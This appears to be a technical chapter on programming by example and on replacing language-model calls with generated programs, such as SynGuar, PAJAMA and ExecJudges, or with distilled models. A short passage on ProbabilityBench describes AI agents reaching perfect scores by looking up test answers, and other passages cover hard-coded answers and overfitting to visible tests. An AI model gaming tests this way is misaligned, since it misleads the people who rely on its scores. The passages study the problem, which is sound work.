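Suppose someone gives a single example of what a program should do, that the input 2 should produce 4. The program x + x reproduces the example. So do x * x and "if x is 2, return 4, otherwise return 0". On the input 3, these programs return 6, 9 and 0. Adding the example (3, 6) rules out x * x and the special-case program, but a version of the latter with the extra rule "if x is 3, return 6" fits both examples. Adding (0, 0) instead would have ruled out none of the three original programs.

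Researchers call the construction of programs from input-output pairs programming by example, and the software that does it a synthesizer. The best-known one is FlashFill, in Microsoft Excel. The user types a few reformatted cells, and FlashFill writes a small program that fills in the rest of the column. A synthesizer's hypothesis space, H, is the set of all programs it could return. Given a set of examples S, the consistent programs are

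H_S = {p in H : p(x) = y for every pair (x, y) in S}.

Each new example either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged. The target, the program the user has in mind, belongs to H_S if the language can express it, but the examples do not distinguish it from the other members.

If the language allows special cases, examples determine nothing about any other input. The ticket engineer's program reproduces the model's labels on 2,000 old tickets. For any other ticket and any of the five labels, some program also reproduces all 2,000 labels and gives the new ticket that label. With |X| possible inputs and |Y| possible outputs, m examples leave |Y|^(|X| − m) possible functions, and at each unseen input, every output is given by the same number of these functions. Automated bug fixing has the same problem. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes generated repairs that pass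 the given tests but fail others.

### How a synthesizer picks one program

Since the examples can't decide between consistent programs, something else has to. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let P(p) be the probability that p is the target, judged before seeing any examples. The examples reduce the probability of every inconsistent program to zero and scale up the rest equally. So if p and q both reproduce S,

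P(p | S) / P(q | S) = P(p) / P(q).

If x + x was twice as likely as x * x before any examples, it is still twice as likely after the examples (2, 4) and (0, 0). A thousand more examples on which the two programs agree would not change the odds either.

Many synthesizers return the shortest program consistent with the examples. This works if the target program is short in the language used, but length depends on the language. If "square" is a built-in function, square(x) may be shorter than x + x. A better argument for preferring short programs is that there are few of them, so a short program that fits many examples is less likely than a long one to fit by accident.

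Other synthesizers rank the consistent programs by a score, or assign them probabilities learned from earlier tasks. Either way, the designer assumes that the new task resembles the old ones. A designer can also restrict the language. FlashFill's language has common text patterns, operations for cutting and joining strings, and a limited kind of loop. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) describes such a restricted language as a way to hard-code an engineer's knowledge of which programs are promising. However, the synthesizer can't find a target program outside the language.

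### Counting the programs that remain

*SYNGUAR* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) tried to avoid such assumptions. It calculated how many examples are needed to make it safe to return any program consistent with them, without judging which is most plausible.

In the running example, the program must find the first four words of a string and put commas between them, so that "0E-E 2 u7kuZ85" becomes "0E,E,2,u7kuZ85". The synthesizer writes programs in a language similar to FlashFill's. After two examples, it returned a program that took the first two characters as the first word, because the first separator came after two characters in both examples. It was still returning wrong programs after nine examples.

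The tool, SynGuar, counts the consistent programs after each example without having to list them. If a program joins two parts, with 1,000 consistent choices for one part and 500 for the other, there are 500,000 consistent programs of that form. Multiplying and adding such counts gives an upper limit on the size of H_S, even when H_S is extremely large.

To turn the count into a guarantee, Wang and colleagues use a theorem from 1987. Let ε be the error rate the user will tolerate and δ the acceptable chance of ending up with a worse program. A synthesizer that returns a program consistent with m independent random examples meets this standard if

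m > (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

This is the previous section's formula for an engineer who keeps whichever of K candidates passes her checks, solved for the number of checks. The formula was hard to use there because nobody could list all the programs she might have written, but in a restricted language, software can count them.

The table shows the count for the word-splitting task and the number of further examples the theorem then requires for ε = 5% and δ = 2%.

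| Examples seen | Consistent programs | Further examples required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^42 | about 2,000 |
| 2 | about 10^20 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | about 10^12 | about 630 |
| 4 | 304,128 | 331 |
| 5 | 304,128 | 331 |
| 6 | 864 | 214 |
| 9 | 144 | 178 |
| 12 | 18 | 137 |

The first twelve examples eliminate nearly every candidate program, but testing the 18 that remain still requires 137 more. All 18 reproduce the first twelve examples, so those examples cannot distinguish between them. A survivor that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes 137 fresh examples with probability 0.95^137, or about 0.09%. If all 18 are that bad, the chance that at least one passes is at most 1.6%, which is within the 2% allowance.

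Of the 137 examples, 79 would be needed even if only one of the 18 candidates survived, because ln(1) is zero but ln(1/δ) is not. That program would be the target if the target were in the language, but Wang and colleagues don't assume that it is, so the survivor might only be the language's best imitation of the target.

SynGuar therefore works in two phases. It first draws examples for as long as they shrink the set enough to justify drawing more. It then draws the number of examples that the theorem requires and returns a program consistent with all the examples from both phases. For word-splitting, it used 12 examples in the first phase and 137 in the second, for a total of 149. If it had applied the theorem after one example, it would have needed more than ten times as many. Wang and colleagues prove that, with their stopping rule and small enough steps, the total is at most twice what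 the best possible rule of this type would need.

They tested it with two synthesizers, each on its own set of string-editing tasks, and counted a run as correct only if the resulting program was equivalent to the target.

| Synthesizer and examples | Tasks correct in every run | Runs correct |
|---|---|---|
| PROSE with SynGuar, about 197 examples | 14 of 16 | 481 of 512 |
| PROSE, 4 random examples | 0 of 16 | 176 of 512 |
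| STUN with SynGuar, about 357 examples | 53 of 59 | 159 of 177 |
| STUN, 4 random examples | 33 of 59 | 121 of 177 |

Plain STUN solved 36 of the 59 tasks with the benchmark's own examples instead of random ones. The comparison is uneven because SynGuar used roughly 50 to 90 times as many examples as the runs with four. It still shows that four examples, a number earlier researchers had used, are too few for these tasks unless the synthesizer has other information. The tasks also suited the method, because Wang and colleagues started with 100 tasks for STUN and left out 41, either because the output was a yes or no or because they couldn't write the target within the size limit.

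A spreadsheet user won't type 197 examples, but someone replacing a language model can get them with 197 model calls. The harder problem is the number of possible programs. If the ticket engineer writes ordinary code, she could count every possible file of a given length. There are 2^8000 files of 1,000 bytes. The natural logarithm of that number is about 5,545, so for ε = 5% the theorem requires about 111,000 examples. For a 100-byte program, it requires about 11,000. She would need far fewer examples with a separate validation sample, whose size doesn't depend on the length of her program.

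The guarantee covers only the distribution the examples were drawn from. For PROSE, Wang and colleagues generated random strings of 8 to 16 characters from letters, digits, spaces and a few separators. These strings contain no apostrophes, so the program could be wrong on every surname with an apostrophe, such as "O'Brien", and still stay within the 5% limit.

### Why a richer language can make things worse

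A richer language can express more targets, but it also contains more wrong programs that fit the examples, so ruling them out takes more examples. For targets that needed no "if", SynGuar required 141 to 419 examples when it searched only programs without "if". When it returned a program with one "if" for the same targets, it needed about 1,166 more examples on average.

*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) studies this effect in a synthesizer that works with a checker. The user supplies a logical specification and a grammar that defines the allowed programs. The synthesizer proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and the checker either proves that it meets the specification or returns a counterexample. The synthesizer then adds the counterexample to the examples and tries again.

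In one study, researchers ran five program synthesizers on 180 problems, using six increasingly expressive grammars and a 30-minute limit. Each problem asked for a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop and lets a verifier prove the loop correct. Every synthesizer failed on some problems that it had solved with a less expressive grammar. For example, allowing multiplication by a constant caused one synthesizer to fail on 21 such problems.

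A richer grammar can slow a tool down because it takes longer to search or because it offers more wrong candidates. To separate the two causes, Padhi and colleagues counted rounds in one of the tools. In 67% of the cases that became slower with a richer grammar, the number of rounds stayed the same, which suggests that the longer search was the cause. In 27%, the number went up, so the tool had proposed more candidates that fitted the examples but failed the specification. They call this overfitting, by analogy with machine learning.

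The tool solved one problem in 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with a grammar that could only compare numbers. With the richest grammar, it took 88 rounds and 68 seconds. Along the way, it proposed conditions involving terms such as x²y > 1, which fit the examples by chance but had nothing to do with the loop. But with the poorest grammar, which allowed only tests of equality, it couldn't solve the problem.

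Padhi and colleagues also prove when overfitting must be possible. Take a finite set X of inputs and a finite set Y of outputs. The number of different sets of m examples is

C(|X|, m) · |Y|^m,

where C(|X|, m) is the number of ways to choose m inputs. If a grammar can express more functions than this, at least one of them has no set of m examples that singles it out. The proof is a counting argument. If every function had an identifying set of examples, no two functions could share one, so there would be at least as many sets as functions. With ten inputs and yes/no outputs, there are 120 × 8 = 960 sets of three examples and 1,024 possible functions. A grammar that expresses all 1,024 must therefore contain a target for which any three examples also fit a wrong program.

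This condition is sufficient for overfitting but not necessary, so a smaller grammar can overfit too. The version for infinitely many inputs requires more functions than even an infinite numbered list could hold. No real programming language meets it, because programs are finite texts and such a list could hold all of them. Whatever the grammar's size, adding programs to it never reduces the number of wrong programs that fit the examples.

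By a related theorem, if the grammar is rich enough for a given m, then for every synthesizer of this type there is a solvable problem that it can't solve with m counterexamples but another synthesizer can. So no choice of preferences among the candidates is best for every target.

Padhi and colleagues' definition needs a standard beyond the examples, so they say it doesn't apply to ordinary programming by example, where any program that fits the examples counts as a solution. It does apply to a surrogate, because the reference model determines the right output for every input. In the experiments, a checker caught each wrong candidate and another round followed. The ticket engineer has no checker, so a wrong candidate goes into service unless she finds a counterexample some other way.

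The remedy is to try small grammars before large ones. In the simplest version, the user runs one copy of the synthesizer for each grammar in parallel and takes the first solution. Failures then tended to keep falling as the grammars grew richer, instead of falling at first and then rising. Running six copies takes a lot of computation, so Padhi and colleagues also built a version that interleaves the grammars in one search. It solved 117 problems from a 2018 competition in 429 seconds, including two that no entrant had solved. The competition's winner solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

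Trying simple programs first helps when one of them is correct, and the checker guarantees that any program returned is correct. An engineer who has only examples can also start with simple rules and add complexity when they fail, as SynGuar does by first trying programs without an "if". But the first simple program that fits her examples may be wrong, and she has no proof that would reveal the error.

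### Whether language models bring a better prior

A language model trained on a lot of human code has learned which programs people tend to write. Given the example (2, 4), it will probably suggest doubling or squaring long before a program that treats 2 as a special case. Li and Ellis describe a model that was given "NY" to "New York", "CA" to "California" and "AK" to "Alaska", and wrote a lookup table that also contained Alabama, which the examples alone could not have supplied. The same knowledge would produce a wrong entry if the abbreviations were a company's office codes and "AL" stood for Albany.

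Li and Ellis found in 2024 that language models were poor at programming by example without special training. They fine-tuned an open code model on synthetic problems, had it generate many programs for each task, discarded those that contradicted the examples and returned one of the rest at random. The model's first attempt was almost never right, but it did well with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a hard set of text-editing tasks, the returned program passed every held-out test on 82% of tasks, compared with 33% for FlashFill.

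A correct program was among the candidates on 88% of tasks. So on about 6% of tasks, the model had written a correct program, but random selection returned a wrong one that fitted the examples equally well. These cases make up a third of its failures, and a better generator would not have prevented them.

The advantage also depended on the training problems resembling the test problems. A smaller version of the model scored 76% when they did, and 59% when the training problems came from a different and generally easier collection. Training the model further on unlabelled problems of the new kind recovered part of the loss, but did not help with problems very unlike any it could already solve.

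Repeating this measurement on today's large models is hard because outsiders don't know what those models were trained on. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by training their own models on a small arithmetic language. They enumerated all programs with up to six operations and measured how similar each pair was in structure and in behaviour. This let them choose exactly how different the test programs were from the training programs.

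Performance fell by more than 30% when the models had to write programs with structures outside the range seen in training. Training on programs that were diverse in both structure and behaviour raised the single-attempt success rate from about 10% to about 19% on test programs from a different distribution. More computing power also helped, but each equal gain required multiplying the computation by the same factor.

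These models had plenty of examples, with 1,000 input-output pairs per task, but they mostly had trouble finding a program that fit them. An owner can detect that failure by running the program on the examples. If several programs fit all the examples, though, this check won't reveal whether the model chose the wrong one. Du (2026) studied that choice directly in *When Is Program Structure Required?*

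Du's programs are short lists of replacement rules. One program replaces "ex" with "azw" and then "wa" with "y", which turns "dzexa" into "dzazwa" and then into "dzazy". The single rule "replace exa with azy" gives the same result. For each of 120 such two-rule programs, Du assembled five examples that a single rule could also explain, and confirmed this by checking every possible single rule. A sixth example then either fit the single-rule explanation or ruled it out. Here, "iiiexa" fits it, while "wbawex" rules it out because the program changes that string even though it contains no "exa".

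When the six examples allowed the shortcut, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found a program that fitted all of them on 67 of 120 tasks. Of those 67 programs, 60 were correct on the other test string that the shortcut gets right but failed both strings that need two rules. When the sixth example excluded the shortcut, the model fitted the examples on only 12 tasks. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, the number of tasks fell from 52 to 15.

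Across three models, 21 programs passed all nine of a task's examples, including those the models had not seen, but used different rules from the target. Some may behave identically to the target on every string, but nine examples can't establish that.

Du's evidence on the abilities of language models is limited, because the largest of the three models has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and Qwen reached its 8,192-token limit on 101 of the 120 tasks without the shortcut. A stronger model would surely find more two-rule programs. But when the shortcut also fits the examples, a stronger model would have no better grounds for choosing between the two programs, because both are valid answers. To choose correctly, it would need a prior that happens to favour this target, a description of the task, or another example from the reference model.

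### Test inputs that the program leaves unchanged

Du then ran the programs on two sets of new strings, each with 32 strings per target. The first set contained random strings, and the second contained strings on which both rules act. The targets leave 3,325 (86.6%) of the 3,840 random strings unchanged.

That makes the random strings a very forgiving test, since a program that does nothing agrees with the targets on 86.6% of them.

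Besides the language models, Du tested a search program that tries single rules before pairs. When the shortcut was available, the search found a one-rule program that fitted the examples on all 120 tasks. These one-rule programs agreed with the targets on 87.2% of random strings but on only 0.42% of strings where both rules act. An auditor who saw only the higher figure might think the programs were nearly right, although they barely did better than leaving every string unchanged.

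With the shortcut excluded, Qwen and Olmo matched the targets on only 1.93% to 5.78% of strings where both rules act, depending on the model and the number of examples. The models often failed to return a usable program, and these figures count a missing program as wrong on every string. For the tasks with six examples, the next table averages only over the programs the models returned, to separate wrong programs from missing ones.

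| Source of the programs | Usable programs, of 120 | Agreement on random strings | Agreement where both rules act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 120 | 87% | 0% |
| Search, shortcut available | 120 | 87% | 0.4% |
| Search, shortcut excluded | 95 | 89% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, shortcut excluded | 19 | 76% | 17% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, shortcut excluded | 21 | 72% | 11% |

The search program's two-rule answers were right on about half of the strings where both rules act, and its one-rule answers were right on almost none. On random strings, their accuracy differed by less than two percentage points, a gap that would be unlikely to show up in a sample of 400. The language models' programs were right on over 70% of random strings but wrong on more than four in five of the strings where both rules act.

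The support company would have the same problem if the model put 87% of its tickets under "none of these", because a program that always returned that label would have a fidelity of 87%. The engineer would notice this if she computed fidelity separately for each class.

A set of examples should include inputs that the target leaves unchanged, because they show where a rule must not act. One of Du's targets replaces "f" with "fdd" and then "db" with "c", so it leaves "iyxbdc" alone. The rule "replace b with dc" fitted every other example for that task, but this one ruled it out because the rule would have turned "iyxbdc" into "iyxdcdc".

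## Programs that language models write to replace model calls

Most of the systems in the previous section worked only from examples, but a language model can also read a description of the task. Given definitions of the five ticket labels, it can write a labelling program in a single call, and the company can then run that program on every ticket at almost no cost.

Huang and colleagues built Alchemist, an early system of this kind. One of their datasets has 7,569 documents about cancer. Labelling them one at a time with GPT-4 cost more than $1,200. Having GPT-4 write ten labelling programs instead took ten calls and cost $0.70.

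Their main experiments used the cheaper GPT-3.5. In one arm the model labelled every training item, and in the other it wrote ten programs that did the labelling. The researchers then trained a small neural network on each set of labels and tested each network against the correct answers. The table shows accuracy, except for SMS, where it shows the F1 score.

| Dataset | Task | Model labels each item | Ten programs label the items |
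|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | topic | 71.6% | 96.8% |
| French | sentiment | 61.1% | 69.0% |
| MedAbs | topic | 31.1% | 34.6% |
| YouTube | spam | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| Finance | sentiment | 64.1% | 66.0% |
| SMS | spam | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| IMDb | sentiment | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| Yelp | sentiment | 84.5% | 57.5% |

Huang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 12.9%, but that covers only the five datasets where the programs did better. The average over all eight is 2.7%. Both large losses were on reviews, and much of the Yelp loss seems to have come from using a weak model to write the programs. When GPT-4 wrote the Yelp programs, their combined labels were 82% accurate, compared with 65% when GPT-3.5 wrote them.

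None of these figures measures fidelity to GPT-3.5. On the cancer documents, the two sets of labels must have differed often, because the networks trained on them scored 25 points apart. The programs would suit an owner who wanted better labels but would be a poor surrogate for one who needed GPT-3.5's own.

### Combining several noisy programs

Each of the ten programs makes mistakes, so Alchemist combines their answers by weak supervision, a technique that estimates how reliable each source is without any correct labels. A simple version shows how this is possible. Take three programs that each answer +1 or −1, and suppose that their errors are independent. Let λ_i be program i's answer and a_i the probability that it is right. Then

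E[λ_i·λ_j] = (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1).

The left side depends only on how often two programs agree, which anyone can count. Three programs make three pairs, which is enough to solve for each accuracy:

(2a_1 − 1)² = E[λ_1·λ_2] · E[λ_1·λ_3] / E[λ_2·λ_3].

Suppose programs 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three averages are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If each program is better than guessing, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Each program's vote gets the weight ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is its accuracy, so more accurate programs count for more. If program 1 answers +1 and the others answer −1, the weights almost cancel, and −1 has only a 51% probability of being right when both answers are equally common. A plain majority vote would also give −1, but it wouldn't show that the two answers are almost equally likely.

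The method depends on the programs' errors being independent. If programs 1 and 2 are copies of each other, they agree on every item, and the formula gives both an accuracy of 100% however bad they are. Programs that one language model writes from similar prompts will probably share some errors.

### Function calls and invoices

Trooskens and colleagues tested generated code on two business tasks, with very different results. In the first, the system had to pick the right software function for a request and fill in its parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the code in advance, which then completed 384 of 400 cases (96%) without calling the model again. Generating the code took 9,600 tokens and a direct model call took 552, so the code saves tokens overall after about 17 uses.

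The second task was to extract information from 5,680 invoices, many badly scanned, in the formats of hundreds of vendors. Regular expressions alone (patterns that match text) got 20.3% of key fields, such as the invoice number and the total, right, while the model got 80.0%. The gap is 59.7 points, though Trooskens and colleagues call it 80 points. The patterns did worst on customer names (10.1%) and amounts of money (9.2%). They came closer to the model on line items, with 59.7% against 74.5%. The researchers don't say who wrote the patterns, so a more careful set might do better.

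They also built a hybrid in which generated code controls the order of the steps and calls the model to read each field. It matched the model on key fields and reached 80.4% on line items. Its median time per invoice was 2.7 seconds, compared with 6.3 for the model alone, though slow retries raised its mean to 10.3 seconds. This design makes a workflow more predictable, but it still uses the model to read the fields, which was the part that was hard to replace.

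Trooskens and colleagues also claim that the function-calling code ran with "100% reliability" once it had passed validation. This follows from how they count, because the last stage of validation rejects any program whose output differs from a known correct output. All 16 failures were rejections at that stage, so every program that remained had, by definition, given the right output.

The researchers don't describe a separate set of new requests, and they label the result a "simulated ablation". If each of the 384 programs had handled one new, independent request without error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 0.8%. Outputs already used to select the programs can't support even that bound. Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, which publishes the system's code, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

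### Programs that judge other models' replies

The best evidence that programs can replace model calls comes from the task of judging which of two replies to a question is better. Developers use language models to make millions of these judgments, and each one normally requires a model call.

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, replaced the judge with a committee of programs called PAJAMA. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs for each dataset, following ten criteria such as relevance, readability and specific evidence. Each program scores both replies and abstains if the scores are too close. The researchers used up to 500 pairs with known answers to set that margin, discard programs no better than chance and keep the best 8 to 21. They then combined the programs' votes using weak supervision. The system can also pass uncertain pairs to a language model, but the figures here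 are for the programs alone. A later section covers this kind of run-time check.

| Dataset | Source of the correct answers | Programs | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8% | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| MultiPref | people | 72.2% | 75.6% | 68.4% |
| PandaLM | people | 70.4% | 79.9% | 82.6% |
| Preference-700K | people and models | 67.8% | 73.7% | 72.1% |
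| All pairs | | 78.1% | 87.7% | 85.7% |

Huang and colleagues say the programs came within 8 points of the strongest proprietary judge, which they take to be GPT-5. GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-5, and the programs trailed it by 9.6 points.

The answers counted as correct in Prometheus and JudgeLM are GPT-4's verdicts, so scores on those two datasets measure agreement with GPT-4. Together they contain more than half of all the pairs. Where people supplied the answers, the programs beat GPT-5 by almost four points on MultiPref but trailed it by twelve on PandaLM. The researchers had removed ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, so every judge would probably score lower on unfiltered pairs.

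The programs judged 439 pairs a second on one desktop processor, while GPT-4.1 judged fewer than two a second. Writing 80 programs cost about $7, whereas labelling 20,000 Prometheus pairs with GPT-4 would have cost $364.

Choosing among programs helped more than adding more of them. Twenty programs drawn at random averaged 71.1% and fifty averaged 71.4%, while the selected committees reached 78.1%. When Huang and colleagues removed the criteria from the prompt, the programs repeated one another's logic, and accuracy on JudgeLM fell from 81.1% to 66.6%.

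### Programs that grade search results

To compare search engines, researchers need to know how relevant each document is to each query. In the TREC evaluations, assessors trained by NIST, the US standards institute, grade documents by hand. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short programs per query to grade the documents.

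ExecJudges uses three programs written by a language model to grade passages for a query, such as one about when the Salvation Army was founded. Each program checks whether a passage is on the subject, whether it offers some answer, whether that answer is exact, and whether the passage deals mainly with the query. A fixed formula turns these four yes/no results into a grade from 0 to 3. ExecJudges then averages the three programs' grades and rounds down. In one version, the model receives the official grading guidelines and examples from other queries, but no grades for this query. In another, it also receives 16 passages for this query that people have graded.

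The table compares the programs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded up to 100 passages per call. Krippendorff's α measures how well each method agrees with the NIST assessors, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Collection | Programs, no grades | Sonnet, no grades | Programs, 16 grades | Sonnet, 16 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL 2019 (development) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
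| DL 2020 (development) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| DL 2021 (pilot) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| DL 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| DL 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Robust04 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Agichtein and colleagues emphasize that programs without grades match Sonnet on DL 2019 to 2021, the collections they used to design the method. They also ran significance tests on three held-out collections, against Sonnet grading one passage per call. The programs without grades were worse on all three, with α of 0.51 against 0.58 on DL 2022, 0.37 against 0.50 on Robust04 and 0.50 against 0.69 on TREC-COVID.

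Sixteen human grades improved the programs substantially, and on most of the passage collections they then agreed with the assessors more than Sonnet did with the same grades. But the researchers had picked those passages to cover every grade about equally, which is only possible if someone has already graded them. When the model writing the programs was given only the three passages that best matched the query's words, α changed by at most 0.03. In another test, it was given 64 graded passages, of which only about five were relevant, and the programs did worse than with no grades because they labelled too few passages relevant.

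The programs for one query cost $0.17 to $0.49 to write, however many documents they grade. They become cheaper than Sonnet at roughly 200 to 350 documents per query. On the DL collections as tested, without human grades, Sonnet was cheaper, at less than $0.10 per query.

The programs' grades can separate good search systems from bad ones but are much less useful for finding the best. When Agichtein and colleagues ranked whole systems by these grades, the order was close to the official one, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.87 to 0.94. Among the ten best systems in DL 2022, the correlation was only 0.24 without human grades and 0.69 with them.

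Both projects also depend on a strong model to write the programs. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the relevance programs, α on DL 2021 dropped from 0.65 to 0.34. PAJAMA's accuracy on JudgeLM fell by 8 points when GPT-4o, rather than Claude Opus 4.6, wrote its programs.

Agichtein and colleagues did not test keyword stuffing, in which an author fills a page with the words a program looks for. A page that put "Salvation Army", "founded" and "1865" in one sentence might earn a high grade whatever else it contained. They also did not test whether someone who had read a released program could tune a search engine to its rules. Inserting query terms into a page can also fool language-model judges, but a fixed public rule is presumably easier to exploit.

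### Rules that rely on surface cues

Generated programs mostly look for words and patterns, and they fail when these don't reflect what a text means. One DL 2022 query asks what cold bridging is. A relevant passage explains that heat and cold travel across anything in a wall that isn't insulation. All three programs looked for the phrase "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge". The passage contains none of these, so the programs gave it 0, while the assessors and Sonnet gave it 2.

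All three programs shared the error, so their agreement did not reveal it. Agichtein and colleagues found no correlation between how much the programs disagreed on a query and how badly they did on it. In PAJAMA, by contrast, disagreement within the committee helped identify pairs worth sending to a language model. Its programs follow different criteria, which may make their errors less alike.

The opposite error is to reward a cue unrelated to quality. *Codifying the Judge* took pairs of equally good replies and added headings, bullet points and emojis to one of them. The committee of programs changed its verdict on 23.1% of pairs, more than any of the nine language-model judges tested. The programs gave bonuses for lists and headings. Swapping the order of the replies changed the language models' verdicts on 40% to 94% of pairs but never changed the committee's, because each program scores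 one reply at a time.

Small differences in the instructions for writing a program may determine which cues it rewards. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) describes an earlier version of PAJAMA that gave no credit for citations. Replies padded with fake references won only 2.8% of the time in that version, compared with 47.1% in the 2026 version. The newer instructions include a criterion that treats citations as a sign of reliability, which could explain part of the increase.

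A program with good average accuracy can still fail on most inputs of a particular kind. Alchemist tested programs that language models wrote to tell land birds from water birds directly from the pixels of a photo. A program by GPT-4o used the dominant colour, which often comes from the background. Programs by Claude 3 were right on 78.1% of photos overall but on only 2.2% in the group where they did worst. When a local image model instead gave the programs scores for features such as beak shape, accuracy in the worst group rose to 46.3% and the average barely changed.

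### Hard-coded answers

A program can also pass a test by storing the answers, like the special-case programs in the previous section.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces tasks on which a perfect score is suspicious. Each task is to predict an outcome from a short memo that only partly determines it. One memo describes a paper submitted to a conference. Given that memo, the exact probability of acceptance is 0.86, so the best answer is "accept", which will be wrong 14% of the time. Averaging the best answer's expected accuracy over all memos gives the highest accuracy that anyone could expect from the available information.

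AI agents with access to the test answers could reach perfect accuracy by looking them up. When Dai and colleagues scored the same predictions against the true probabilities instead, the agents' average accuracy was less than perfect.

The ticket engineer can apply the same check when the reference model varies between runs. In an earlier example, the best program that gives one fixed label per ticket would match only 96% of single-run labels on average. If her model varies that much, it gave about 80 of the 2,000 construction labels only by chance, and no general rule could predict them. A program that reproduces all 2,000 must contain special cases for those 80, either openly or as oddly specific keywords, and she should ask how those keywords will affect the labels on new tickets.

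### Programs that pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones

A program can overfit its tests even if it contains no stored answers. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, using programs that had to perform a task and resist attack. These programs did not replace a model, but their writers also had to satisfy a limited set of checks.

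The researchers divided each task's tests into a visible set and a hidden set. In some conditions the model saw the visible tests before writing, and in others it could revise its program up to twice after a failure. They split the tests by type of behaviour or attack, so a hidden test might try the same kind of break-in with a different encoding or separator. They then calculated

share of hidden failures = (programs that pass all visible tests but fail a hidden one) / (programs that pass all visible tests).

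The share was above zero in every setup the benchmarks had in common. A random split would probably have exposed fewer of these failures, because the hidden tests would have been more like the visible ones.

Showing models the visible tests in advance raised success on the hidden tests by an average of 19.3 percentage points, though it lowered success in two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. In a direct comparison, giving the model a short summary of its failures repaired 80 faulty programs and broke no working ones. But revision can only start when a visible test fails. On one benchmark, only 21 of 110 programs triggered a revision, and revision repaired four of them.

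Agichtein and colleagues found the same limit when they tried to repair their relevance programs. They showed the writer its errors on the 16 graded passages and asked for a revision. The error rate on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but α on all other passages changed by no more than 0.006. An engineer who patches her program after each failed ticket should likewise expect fewer errors on those tickets and little change on the rest.

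### Whether readable code is easier to audit

Almost everyone who proposes replacing a model with a program argues that people can read the program. This is a real advantage, because no one can inspect a language model in this way. Agichtein and colleagues traced each program error in their published examples to a particular word list or pattern. Someone who read the cold-bridging programs could see which phrases they accept and could spot any stored answers, which would appear as long strings copied from the examples.

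Readable code is also easy to change. In *Codifying the Judge*, a coding agent edited the programs to remove the bonuses for lists and headings, and the share of verdicts that decoration could change fell from 23.1% to 13.7%. The repair was incomplete, since the decorated reply won 53.3% of pairs after the edit, up from 48.9%. The researchers had told the agent exactly which biases to look for, which made its task easier than finding an unknown fault.

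Reading the code is less helpful for finding what it leaves out. The phrase list for cold bridging looks sensible, and a reader would have to think of other ways to explain the idea before noticing the gap. The list also doesn't show how many real passages use other wording, because that depends on the input distribution. Numerical cut-offs are similarly hard to check by reading. One program accepts an article about whale watching in California only if Californian places appear at least half as often as foreign ones. The rule is easy to understand, but reading it doesn't show whether one half is the right threshold.

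The amount of code also affects how hard an audit is. A typical relevance program has about 70 lines, which a person can check in a few minutes. But for six of the seven collections, Agichtein and colleagues generated more than 1,000 programs, or roughly 70,000 lines. In PAJAMA, a reader has to understand up to 21 programs, along with their margins and voting weights, because no single program determines the verdict.

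Generated code can also be more tangled than code people write. Trooskens and colleagues measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, which is roughly one more than its number of yes/no decisions. Their generated code averaged 23.8, compared with the 8 they give for human code, so a tester would need about 24 inputs instead of 8 to exercise every independent path. Their automated security scanner raised no false alarms on 20 safe pieces of code, but it caught only 15 of 20 deliberately vulnerable ones.

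None of these projects measured whether people who read a program find its errors. Agichtein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well people can read and check their programs. Until someone does, the safest use of reading a program is to decide which tests to run on it. For example, if an engineer sees that her ticket program recognises cancellations by the words "cancel" and "close my account", she can write twenty tickets that request cancellation in other words, give them to both the program and the model, and count how often the two disagree.

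## Small models trained on a larger model's outputs

The ticket engineer can train a small neural network on the language model's answers instead of asking the model to write rules. Nobody can read the network the way they would read a program, but it can learn patterns that no one would think to write as rules.

### How distillation works

A classifier first computes a score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, and a temperature τ controls how evenly it spreads them:

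σ_j(z/τ) = exp(z_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k/τ).

The table shows this for a ticket that the teacher would label "billing".

| Label | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 6 | 86.3% | 41.3% |
| Cancellation | 4 | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Account access | 2 | 1.6% | 15.2% |
| Technical fault | 0 | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| None of these | 0 | 0.2% | 9.2% |

The softened probabilities show the student that the ticket reads a little like a cancellation and much less like a technical fault. The label alone would give it no information about the other four classes. At τ = 1, the smaller probabilities are too close to zero to affect training much.

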